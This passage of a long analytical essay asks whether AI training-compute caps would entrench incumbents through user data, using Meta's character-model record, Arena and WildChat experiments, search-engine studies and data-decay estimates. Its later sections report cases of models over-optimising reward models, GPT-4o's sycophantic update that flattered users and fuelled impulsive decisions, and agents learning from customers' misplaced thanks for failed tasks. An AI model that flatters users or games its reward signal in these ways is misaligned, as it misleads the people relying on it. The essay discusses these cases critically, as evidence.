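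The gap grows quickly if the developer trains on only its best samples. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. An entrant that kept one token in ten would use 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP on practice each cycle and reach the limit in about seven weeks. The incumbent could discard as much of its log without adding to its count, because it would have served those customers anyway.

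Without a cap, this would be a modest problem. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP of training costs around a million dollars. At that price, a year of the more wasteful practice would cost roughly $6 million, which a well-funded entrant could pay. Under a cap that counts practice, the entrant could not legally make up for the waste by buying more compute, so the rule would put it at a disadvantage.

The asymmetry applies only to training on live use. A regulator would count Cursor's attempts in simulated environments the same way as an entrant's. Simulation also lets a developer compare many attempts at the same task, whereas a customer usually wants only one.

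None of the rules described above clearly exempts an incumbent's service, but several could easily have that effect:

- **EU guidelines.** Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, which covers an entrant's practice attempts. Logged replies are also private text generated by a model, so a strict reader would count them too. But the underlying recital refers to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities, and a developer could say that it answered customers for their own sake.
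- **SB 53.** The total covers reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes attempts made for that purpose. Serving a customer months before anyone decides to train on the exchange doesn't fit that description well.
- **MIRI's draft.** Practice attempts are plausibly part of the process that optimizes the model. The agreement expressly allows data centers to keep running existing services, and it has no rule for service whose records later become training data.

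A rule based on causal history would count both practice and service, because it would include any model run that produced training data. Larsen and Dean's separate category for customer traffic that a firm later trains on would also address the problem directly. A regulator could instead count only the compute that directly updates a model's parameters, as the Commission asks in the case of models without systemic risk. That would probably leave out both practice and service, so neither side would gain from a difference in how they are counted.

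A limit on spending would not remove the asymmetry either. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because data made by people costs money but requires no computation. If an entrant buys corrections from professional programmers, the expense can count toward a cost threshold. The incumbent's customers make corrections for free, so those would count toward neither threshold.

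Some counting rules favor entrants. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, and the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out the parent model's compute, noting that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which it partly learned. But they would exempt open resources that a developer gets for free. Under that exemption, an entrant that started from another firm's open model could use its whole allowance for post-training, while an incumbent would have used much of its own on pretraining.

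### Which caps the argument fits

The five-link argument applies to a cap that counts only pretraining, and to a limit on each training run if a developer can split its post-training into short runs, as MIRI's draft might allow. In either case, incumbents could keep learning from users for as long as the cap lasted. A cumulative limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would stop the illustrative loop within months, so the loop probably could not keep widening the gap year after year. Under Miotti's treaty, a firm whose only strong model was above the threshold would have no legal service through which to collect new data.

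Even a strict cumulative limit would leave incumbents some of their advantage, because fine-tuning on a small number of good records needs very little compute. If each of Tencent's 50,000 examples contained 1,000 tokens, one pass through them with the illustrative model would take 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP allowance. A regulator that stopped Cursor's loop would hardly affect this kind of training. If the cap gave every new model a fresh allowance, an incumbent could also start again from a new base model and reuse its best records.

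## How much does user data improve a model whose base stays the same?

Even a strict cap would leave incumbents enough compute to fine-tune on their best user data, so their advantage depends on how much that data improves a model. The cleanest test would be to post-train one base model twice with the same compute, once with a firm's private user data and once with only the data that a firm without users could buy or generate. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Only a firm with many users could run it, and a firm that found a large effect would have little reason to publish it. The best available evidence is Meta's account of one product over 15 versions and smaller experiments that mostly use public conversations.

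The kind of improvement a study measures also matters. A model gains capability when it can do something it couldn't do before, such as solve harder mathematics problems. It gains fit when it uses its existing abilities in ways its users prefer, such as by answering in their language, at the length they want, and without needless refusals. Cursor's Tab model mainly gained fit when it learned to hold back unwanted suggestions. Both kinds of gain can win customers and so bring in more user data. But a lead in fit helps a firm mainly with the sort of people it already serves, while a lead in capability would carry over to new products.

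### Fifteen versions of one model

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested the first seven internally, apart from a few small trials with outside users. It opened the product to the public on July 29, 2024, and released the other eight versions from August onward. The paper gives the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the starting point. Meta released Llama 3.1 only in July 2024, so the earliest versions must have used unreleased checkpoints or an older model, but this doesn't affect the eight public versions.

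Each version came out of the same cycle:

1. Meta logs conversations with the current version, removes those that fail privacy or safety checks, and samples a varied subset. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges.
2. Annotators compare alternative replies in these conversations, mark faults and rewrite poor replies. Some also chat with the characters themselves and judge each reply as they go.
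3. Meta trains reward models on the annotators' comparisons. It trains separate models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within 10 minutes.
4. Candidate models write several replies to each sampled prompt. The reply with the highest reward goes into the fine-tuning set if it scores above a threshold.
5. Meta fine-tunes Llama on these replies and other data, makes small corrections with pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and then applies reinforcement learning.
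6. It tests the result offline and then on live users.

Step 5 goes back to Llama each time, so every public version is a new attempt to improve the same base with more recent data.

For the live tests, Meta randomly assigned users to the new version or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over seven days. It used two measures. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all. For both, the reported lift is relative:

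lift (%) = 100 × (test group's average ÷ control group's average − 1)

Meta doesn't publish the averages. If people in the control group used the characters an average of 2.00 days a week, an 8.8% lift would mean 2.18 days in the test group.

The eight public versions had the following results, with approximate 95% margins of error:

| Version | Release | Breadth lift (%) | Depth lift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
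| 8 | August 2024 | −0.38 ± 1.3 | 3.5 ± 4.4 |
| 9 | September 2024 | 1.73 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 4.5 |
| 10 | September 2024 | 2.09 ± 1.2 | 3.8 ± 3.5 |
| 11 | October 2024 | 4.47 ± 1.0 | 18.2 ± 2.5 |
| 12 | November 2024 | 0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 |
| 13 | January 2025 | 2.12 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 2.3 |
| 14 | February 2025 | 8.8 ± 2.4 | 11.2 ± 3.9 |
| 15 | March 2025 | 0.41 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both the breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. Their detailed results are a little weaker. Version 8 lost slightly in breadth, so only six versions improved on both measures, and only four of those (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved by more than the margin of error on both.

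These are still large gains for a model whose base stayed the same. If Meta compared each version with its immediate predecessor and every gain lasted, the eight results would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. But a seven-day test can't show that a gain lasts, and some of the initial interest in a new version may be due to novelty. The results also follow no steady trend. Version 14 had the best result in breadth and version 15 one of the worst, so it's unclear from these results whether the returns were growing or shrinking. Meta also doesn't report how much user data went into each version, so we can't estimate a learning curve.

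Version 12 failed because Meta optimized too hard against its reward model. On users' prompts, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version. On internal prompts, the rate was only 43.7%. Version 12 had learned to score well on the kind of conversation it was trained on, but real users engaged slightly less. Meta then decided to keep the win rate on users' prompts below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues say that later versions stayed within the limit, but their results show 68.1% for version 14, one of the most successful. A wide gap between the two win rates may therefore be a better warning of over-optimization than a high rate on users' prompts.

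### What the users contributed

Some of these gains had little to do with user data. In version 9, Meta let users ask characters for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, about as much as that version's whole lift. In version 10, the characters began to send pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues name this as the main source of that version's 2.1% lift. A different reinforcement learning algorithm, tested with the same starting model and data, raised breadth by 1.5%. Meta also used models with 405 billion parameters to write some of the candidate replies for fine-tuning, so the deployed model learned partly from models almost six times its size. Versions 11, 13 and 14, which had the largest gains, have no such breakdown.

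Annotators made most of the judgements in the loop, and their preferences supplied the main reward. Meta's users mainly provided the conversations to be judged, which a competitor could not get by hiring people.

Meta tried to use people's reactions more directly but found them unsuitable as a reward for reinforcement learning. People often gave no thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and saved it for the answer that followed, so a reward based on thumbs-ups discouraged questions. Like hearts, thumbs-ups often came as people said goodbye, which encouraged flattery. The ratio of good to bad ratings also differed between, say, romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a reward model could score a reply by recognizing the kind of conversation. It could also base the score on the user's mood earlier in the chat instead of on the latest reply. Meta ended up using two predictions,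 of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues did use reactions in reinforcement learning. Their three versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, so that weight clearly caused the increase in hearts. Safety scores and helpfulness both fell.

The best evidence that it helps to have current users, rather than just old logs, comes from a test by Meta. Meta ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from the latest model's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The newer prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both sets came from Meta's own traffic, so the test shows what a firm loses when its prompts become outdated, but not how far behind a firm with no traffic would be.

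The reward models became outdated too. Meta measured how often they picked the reply that annotators preferred, which guessing would achieve half the time. A model trained on data up to September 2024 scored between 50.0% and 51.3% on three later batches from annotators' live chats with the characters, and higher but still below 58% on later batches of logged conversations. Once Meta included the December batch in training, accuracy on that batch rose from 54.6% to 66.9% for live chats and from 61.9% to 74.2% for logged ones. The new data hardly improved accuracy on older batches. Collecting data therefore helped Meta keep up with a changing product more than it made the reward models steadily better at judging conversation, and a competitor without the older batches would have been at less of a disadvantage than their size suggests.

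Users also help test models. Meta chose its new reinforcement learning algorithm after comparing two on live traffic, which a firm with very few users could not have done reliably. User data can also make some of these tests unnecessary. Han and colleagues scored ten candidate models by predicting how many hearts their replies to 10,000 fixed prompts would earn. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in Meta's live tests, so Meta could reject a model likely to disappoint people before anyone used it. An incumbent thus benefits from its logs even without training on them, although the signal in this case mostly reflects a warm tone.

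### Did the model become more capable?

Version 7 scored 79.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for its Llama baseline. On MATH, it scored 50.5% compared with 68.0%. On their own, these figures suggest that Meta traded capability for engagement. But version 7 came out a week before the public launch, so public users can't explain its losses. The more relevant comparison is between version 7 and version 14, the last one with published scores:

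| Test | Llama baseline | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

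Five of the seven scores rose while Meta was collecting data from the public, but user data probably wasn't the main reason. Most of the rise on MMLU and MATH came with version 8, three weeks after the launch. Meta also mixed Llama 3.1's own post-training data into each version to protect these scores. Version 14 was still below the baseline on every test except MMLU, and on MBPP it was 30 points below. The results suggest that a developer can raise engagement without serious damage to general knowledge. They provide no evidence that chats with fictional characters taught the model mathematics or programming, and there is little reason to expect it.

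Even the improvement in following instructions came mostly before the launch. In Meta's tests, the characters broke their creators' instructions in 26.6% of cases with version 2 and 7.5% with version 7. Annotators and staff produced this gain without a large public audience.

After the launch, fit improved in ways that knowledge tests don't measure. For example, Meta learned from live traffic that the model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. It built training examples from these failures and corrected a bias toward English in its reward model. The failure rate on a hard test set then fell from 75% to 1.5%. A firm without Hindi-speaking users might have taken much longer to discover the problem, though once it knew, it could have fixed the problem by paying writers.

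A small experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) separates fit from capability more clearly than Meta's record does. The paper studies Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The votes determine an influential ranking, and developers receive some of the prompts and votes. The paper estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights had received 29.7% combined.

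To measure how much such data helps, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model three times with the same settings and number of steps, enough for about 166,000 examples. The Arena supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own fine-tuning data. The team then compared each model's replies with those of a similar-sized Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts that Arena users had written.

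| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

With 70% Arena data, the win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score didn't improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. Part of the gain may come from repeated prompts, because 7.3% of those they received from the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about the leaderboard's treatment of open models, but their experiment is easy to understand and the effect is large. The evidence on capability is weaker, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning of this length may not change the score much even when it helps with other tasks.

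The experiment is still informative about competition under a cap, because the data from ordinary people replaced data on mathematics, code and instructions. A developer would face the same choice if a regulator limited post-training compute. A modest amount of data from the right users took the model from clearly worse than its rival to level with it, according to a judge that approximates those users' taste. A firm with different customers might gain nothing from the same data.

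### Training with and without feedback

In Singh's experiment, people supplied both the prompts and the votes. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the value of feedback. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, write new replies to users' messages from WildChat, then trained the same model in four ways.

In the first pair, the model rewrote its unsatisfactory replies, either guided by the user's follow-up message or from scratch without it, and Jin's team trained the model to prefer the rewrites. In the second pair, the model wrote several replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst for training. In one version, the reward model rated general quality. In the other, it was also given a persona, a summary of what that user had liked in earlier conversations.

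They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of general requests, and on later conversations of 100 WildChat users, where a language model judged which reply each user would prefer. The win rates were:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | WildChat users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 34.7 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 35.2 | 52.0 |
| General reward model | 77.0 | 47.9 |
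| Reward model with personas | 77.9 | 51.3 |

On general requests, feedback and personas added less than one point, and nearly all the improvement came from the training method and a reward model that anyone could download. On the later conversations, feedback and personas added 5.7 and 3.4 points, which is a gain in fit. But every trained version used real users' prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the prompts themselves helped.

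Filtering out bad rewrites with a reward model mattered far more than this. Without the filter, feedback raised the scores by only about 3 points on either kind of test. With it, feedback raised them by 23 points for WildChat users and 18 on general requests. Conversations from 1,268 users also worked better than a similar amount of data from 10 very active ones, which agrees with what Peng's team found for reward models.

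Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four demanding benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This looks like a gain in capability, but the user feedback was simulated. No public dataset of real conversations about hard reasoning problems was available, so the team took 10,000 incorrect solutions from an existing mathematics dataset and simulated a user who pointed to the faulty step, which human annotators had already marked. The result suggests that corrections from competent users could improve reasoning, and also that a firm can get such corrections without any users.

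The experiment by Peng and colleagues comes closer to testing how real feedback affects general ability. They used their reward model, trained on WildChat users' reactions, to train the same small Llama model on 20,000 prompts from another public dataset. For comparison, they repeated the training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. The Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with their reward model and to 60.4 with ArmoRM.

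About half of the gain was therefore available without user feedback. The other half came mostly from two tests of how well a model handles open-ended requests. On Arena Hard, for example, the reward model trained on users' reactions raised the score from 55.7 to 63.5, while ArmoRM raised it to 57.7. In mathematics the additional gains were small, at 1.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH-500, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ArmoRM did better (50.3 against 48.9). The reward model trained on users' reactions also has a newer base model than ArmoRM, which may explain some of its lead.

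Gains in fit can be worth a lot of money in a narrow business application, as a trial at Airbnb illustrates. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 customer support employees used a language model to draft replies. The system retrieved relevant documents and then wrote two suggestions. During normal work on more than 5,000 cases, the employees noted which suggestion they preferred, why they used or rejected it, which documents were relevant and what information was missing.

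Zhao's team compared the original system with two others, one trained on conventional annotations made outside live work and one trained on live records. Helpfulness was 0.658 for the original system, 0.691 with conventional annotations and 0.713 with live records. The share of relevant documents found in the first 75 results was 63.4% for the original, 67.0% with conventional annotations and 70.8% with live records. Depending on the measure, conventional annotations produced about 40% to 70% of the improvement that live records did. The test cases came from the live records, which probably favored the system trained on them. Employees used that system's suggestions 4.5% more often than the original's.

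Part of the benefit was speed, because the new process cut the time Airbnb needed to update its models from three months to weeks. But the live records were deliberate annotations by trained staff, so they were much richer than the clicks and complaints that a chatbot collects from the public. Forty people were enough to produce them. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training on other models and found consistent gains for small and medium ones, but mixed effects on helpfulness for a 70-billion-parameter model that was already strong. If that pattern holds more widely, the same data would help a leading developer less than experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters suggest.

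### What more data adds

Two studies from 2026 provide better evidence that real interactions can improve general ability. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model of similar size to the ones above, on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, not only on messages that contain clear feedback. The conversations yielded about 50,000 records, each with a context, a reply and the user's next message. The model improved on every benchmark in the main test, including MMLU-Pro and tests of instruction following and open-ended requests.

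This result is compatible with Singh's finding that Arena data did nothing for MMLU, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Singh's team held the amount of training constant, so every Arena example displaced one about mathematics, code or another subject. The Qwen experiment added training to a finished model and compared it with the model before that training. User data can therefore improve general ability when it is added to existing training, even if it is a poor substitute for other data. A developer with plenty of post-training compute left under a cap could use both kinds of data.

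The value of a large user base depends partly on how much a model's gains grow with more data, and *Vela* (2026) is one of the few papers to measure this directly. It fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on random subsets of a dataset built from user behavior, ranging from 4,700 to 75,000 examples. On the project's own benchmark, the score rose from 51.5 before fine-tuning to 59.2 with 4,700 examples and 63.0 with 75,000. The average on general tests outside the training data also rose, from 55.8 with the smallest subset to 58.2 with the largest, and every subset beat the original model.

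The first 4,700 examples produced two-thirds of the total gain on the benchmark. The next four doublings, to 75,000 examples, added about one point each on average. If that rate continued, a firm with 100 times as many examples as its competitor would lead by about six points. But the measurements cover only a sixteenfold range, and the score was still rising at 75,000 examples. They don't show where the curve would flatten for a firm with hundreds of millions of records.

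## What limits the value of user data?

Search engines have gathered user records on that scale for years, and economists have measured how much the records improve search results. The comparison with language models is imperfect because a search engine relies heavily on what earlier users clicked after the same or a similar query, while a language model can generalize from one request to a quite different one. But nobody has published comparable measurements for chatbots or agents with very large numbers of users.

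### Diminishing returns and rare requests

Schäfer and Sapi studied Yahoo searches in *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023). According to an earlier draft, *Data Network Effects* (2019), they had about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in the summer of 2010, and counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. A keyword's success rate rose as more people searched for it, but by less and less.

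Yahoo also learned more from a search when it knew more about the searcher. For keywords that started with a 25% success rate and drew 10,000 searches during the month, the success rate rose by about 8 percentage points if the people searching had long histories on Yahoo, and by only 4.8 points if they had short ones. Schäfer and Sapi argue that a long history lets the search engine match a person with similar users, which makes each click more informative. They conclude that studies that ignore this effect may underestimate the advantage of scale. Their data are observational, though, and keywords popular with frequent users may be easier to improve for other reasons.

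*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm and web index fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of user data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. Almost 600 people then rated results for 493 of these queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing where the results came from.

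For popular queries, the quality of results stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which appeared only about once a week in Cliqz's records, quality was much lower and was still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Rare queries made up 74% of all searches in the data, so a search engine that handled only popular queries well would give poor results for most searches. The experiment can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data.

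Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) tested what happens when a smaller firm loses access to a leader's data. For 108 days, they randomly varied whether more than 2 million users of a technology company's search product received suggestions that drew on a leading search engine's autocomplete service. Without the service, users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. Klein and colleagues cite this result in support of their own.

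A larger competitor seems to have less to gain from more user data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing to measure how results for new queries improved as Bing collected more data. They found that quality rose logarithmically, by the same amount with each doubling of the data. By their estimate, access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions.

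Allcott's team also found that people may not respond much to a change of this size. When the team reversed the order of Bing's results for some users, those users noticed the results were worse, but Bing's market share fell by 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9), too little to distinguish from chance.

The difference in how much data each search engine had helps reconcile these studies. Cliqz had so few records that most queries were rare in its data. Bing had only 11% of the market that Allcott's team studied, far less than Google, but they estimated that it already had enough data that more would add little. Under a pretraining cap, a new firm would resemble Cliqz, while an established developer with fewer users than the leader would resemble Bing. User data could therefore protect a group of incumbents from entrants without giving the largest incumbent much of a lead over the others.

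The value of rare cases also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, point out that unusual cases hardly matter to a film recommender but can be a matter of life and death in driving. A driver-assistance system might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of data and need far more to reach 99% or 99.99%. Accuracy would then improve much more slowly as data is added, but the last few percentage points may provide most of the economic value because they make the product safe enough to use.

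Agents face a similar problem when they do long jobs. Suppose a job has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 0.99^50, or 61%, of its jobs. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 95%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step, which would look trivial on many benchmarks, turns an unreliable agent into one a company could leave to work alone. An incumbent's logs could therefore stay valuable long after the average quality of single replies has levelled off, if they contain the rare situations in which agents fail.

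A language model depends less on user data than a search engine does, because pretraining has already taught it about many subjects that few users ask about. Some gaps remain, as when Meta's characters replied in English to messages in Hindi.

### Old records and new traffic

Records also lose value as the world changes. Programmers move to new software libraries, and people ask about this year's news. The model changes too, and a complaint about a mistake no longer helps train it once it has stopped making that mistake. Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, and Meta's method gained less from older prompts than from recent ones.

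The best-known measurement of this decay predates ChatGPT. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) divided Reddit posts by month, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on each month's posts, and estimated how much current text would have produced an equally accurate model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

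Predicting the next word on Reddit is very different from correcting a coding agent, and even within Reddit, data loses value at different rates. A companion paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022), reports that posts about relationships kept their value much longer than posts about politics or world news. Records of people using a particular version of a software tool may well lose value faster than either.

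The theoretical part of Valavi's paper shows that if the thing a model has to predict keeps changing, even an infinite amount of old data is worth only a finite amount of current data. The model can learn last year's patterns perfectly and still be wrong about this year's. Adding old records can even make a model worse, so a firm may do better to discard some. Large datasets also lose a larger percentage of their value as they age than small ones do. A competitor with enough recent data can therefore beat an incumbent with a much larger archive.

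But "enough recent data" still has to come from somewhere. Suppose, as a simplification, that every record loses half its value over a period h, the half-life, and that each firm collects records at a constant rate. The entrant has been collecting for a time t and the incumbent for a longer time T. If the entrant collects a fraction f as much per month, the ratio of its useful stock to the incumbent's is

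R = f × (1 − 2^(−t/h)) / (1 − 2^(−T/h))

Take an entrant that has collected data for one year and an incumbent that has done so for four. The entrant's useful stock, as a share of the incumbent's, would be:

| Half-life of a record | Entrant with equal traffic | Entrant with a tenth of the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 25% | 2.5% |
| Seven years | 29% | 2.9% |
| Six months | 75% | 7.5% |

If user data has a half-life of six months, the incumbent's three-year head start soon stops mattering against an entrant with equal traffic. But an entrant with a tenth of the traffic will never have more than 10% as much useful data as the incumbent. Fast decay therefore makes the incumbent's advantage depend on current use rather than history. If quality rises with the logarithm of useful data, as it did at Bing, the resulting gap in quality persists but doesn't grow.

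Valavi and colleagues therefore advise small firms to build up a stock of data and large firms to concentrate on their flow of new data. They also think a data feedback loop stalls in a changing environment if the firm only accumulates records. An incumbent can avoid this by retraining often, but that requires post-training compute, so a cap that limited post-training would also make the incumbent's traffic less useful.

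A cap on pretraining could also slow the rate at which user data loses value. If developers replaced their base models less often, successive versions would probably make more of the same mistakes, so old corrections would stay relevant for longer. The incumbent's archive would then be worth somewhat more than experience from years of rapid change suggests, though it would still lose value as users' needs changed.

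### When users approve of failures

More data reduces random error in what users tell a developer, but it doesn't help when many users are wrong in the same direction. OpenAI encountered this problem after it updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the update.

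In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It notes that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and says the model's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the problem worse in some cases.

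Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The live comparison had much the same weakness as the ratings, since both measured whether people liked the replies. Ten times as many ratings would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of the same misleading preference. Meta had the same problem on a smaller scale when it optimized version 12 of its characters too hard against its reward model.

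People can also approve of a reply because they can't tell that it failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with two very small language models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters). In one experiment, the models worked as customer service agents for airlines and shops in the τ²-bench simulation, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash playing the customers. Each model handled 30 conversations a day for 30 days. A separate model assessed the customers' reactions, and each night Kongsilp fine-tuned the agent on the conversations that seemed to have satisfied them.

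The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they didn't know whether the agent had changed a booking or processed a return. They often thanked it sincerely when it had not. The separate model generally interpreted their reactions correctly, but only 89 of the 444 conversations it selected (20%) had succeeded. In the rest, customers had thanked the agent despite its failure. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and replied that everything was perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the task.

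After training on customers' reactions, the larger agent completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Misleading thanks explain only part of this drop. When Kongsilp trained the same agent only on conversations that had really succeeded, its score still fell to 13%, apparently because most of those successes were airline tasks and the agent got worse at everything else. With three runs of each version, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The difference is much clearer on airline tasks, where the agent scored 35% after training on true successes and 2% after training on customers' reactions. The smaller agent declined less, probably because it learned from only about two conversations a day.

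Politeness also caused trouble in Kongsilp's other experiments, where agents shopped for simulated users who did know whether they had got the right product. One version of the separate model classified remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as praise, and three of the five agents that learned from it collapsed after one night with one to three such lessons. A stricter version counted only clear verdicts on the result. Four of the five agents that learned from this version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 for agents trained on the true outcome. By day 60, those four had dropped to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but notes that they had only about two lessons a day.

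Kongsilp's employer funded this single-author study of 127 simulated runs. The models were tiny by commercial standards, nobody checked their work between updates, and no real people took part. A firm such as Cursor tests every version before release and would notice an agent that had stopped completing tasks. The result about unseen outcomes depends less on model size, because even a model that interpreted human reactions perfectly couldn't recover information the human never had.

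Developers can get around the problem by tracking what happens after the conversation. Kongsilp suggests checking whether users later return a product or cancel a booking, because politeness affects what people say more than what they do. In software, failed tests and reverted edits can provide similar evidence. This would favor firms whose products record the consequences of an agent's work. A small company that runs a booking system can see whether a customer cancelled a flight, while a chatbot developer with hundreds of millions of users may see only that the customer said thanks.

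### Does the base model set a ceiling?

Even accurate and current user data might only help a model do more often what its base model could already do occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities the base model lacks. The dispute matters more when pretraining compute is capped, because developers could no longer raise such a limit by using more of it.

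To separate new abilities from greater reliability, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. If it has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each problem 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model solves only one. Training has made the model much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but has reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

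Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. The team concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions that its base could already produce. Because a base model could sometimes guess the answer to a mathematics problem, they also read its reasoning on the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution. In contrast, models distilled from a stronger model's reasoning did solve problems that their base models could not.

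Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions. On some tasks, the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, more training didn't widen the range of problems it could solve and sometimes narrowed it. The starting model had learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so it may have had unused abilities that an ordinary base model of its size would lack.

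Both results may be right, each for different tasks. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but just within reach. It added little on problems the models had already mastered or could not solve at all.

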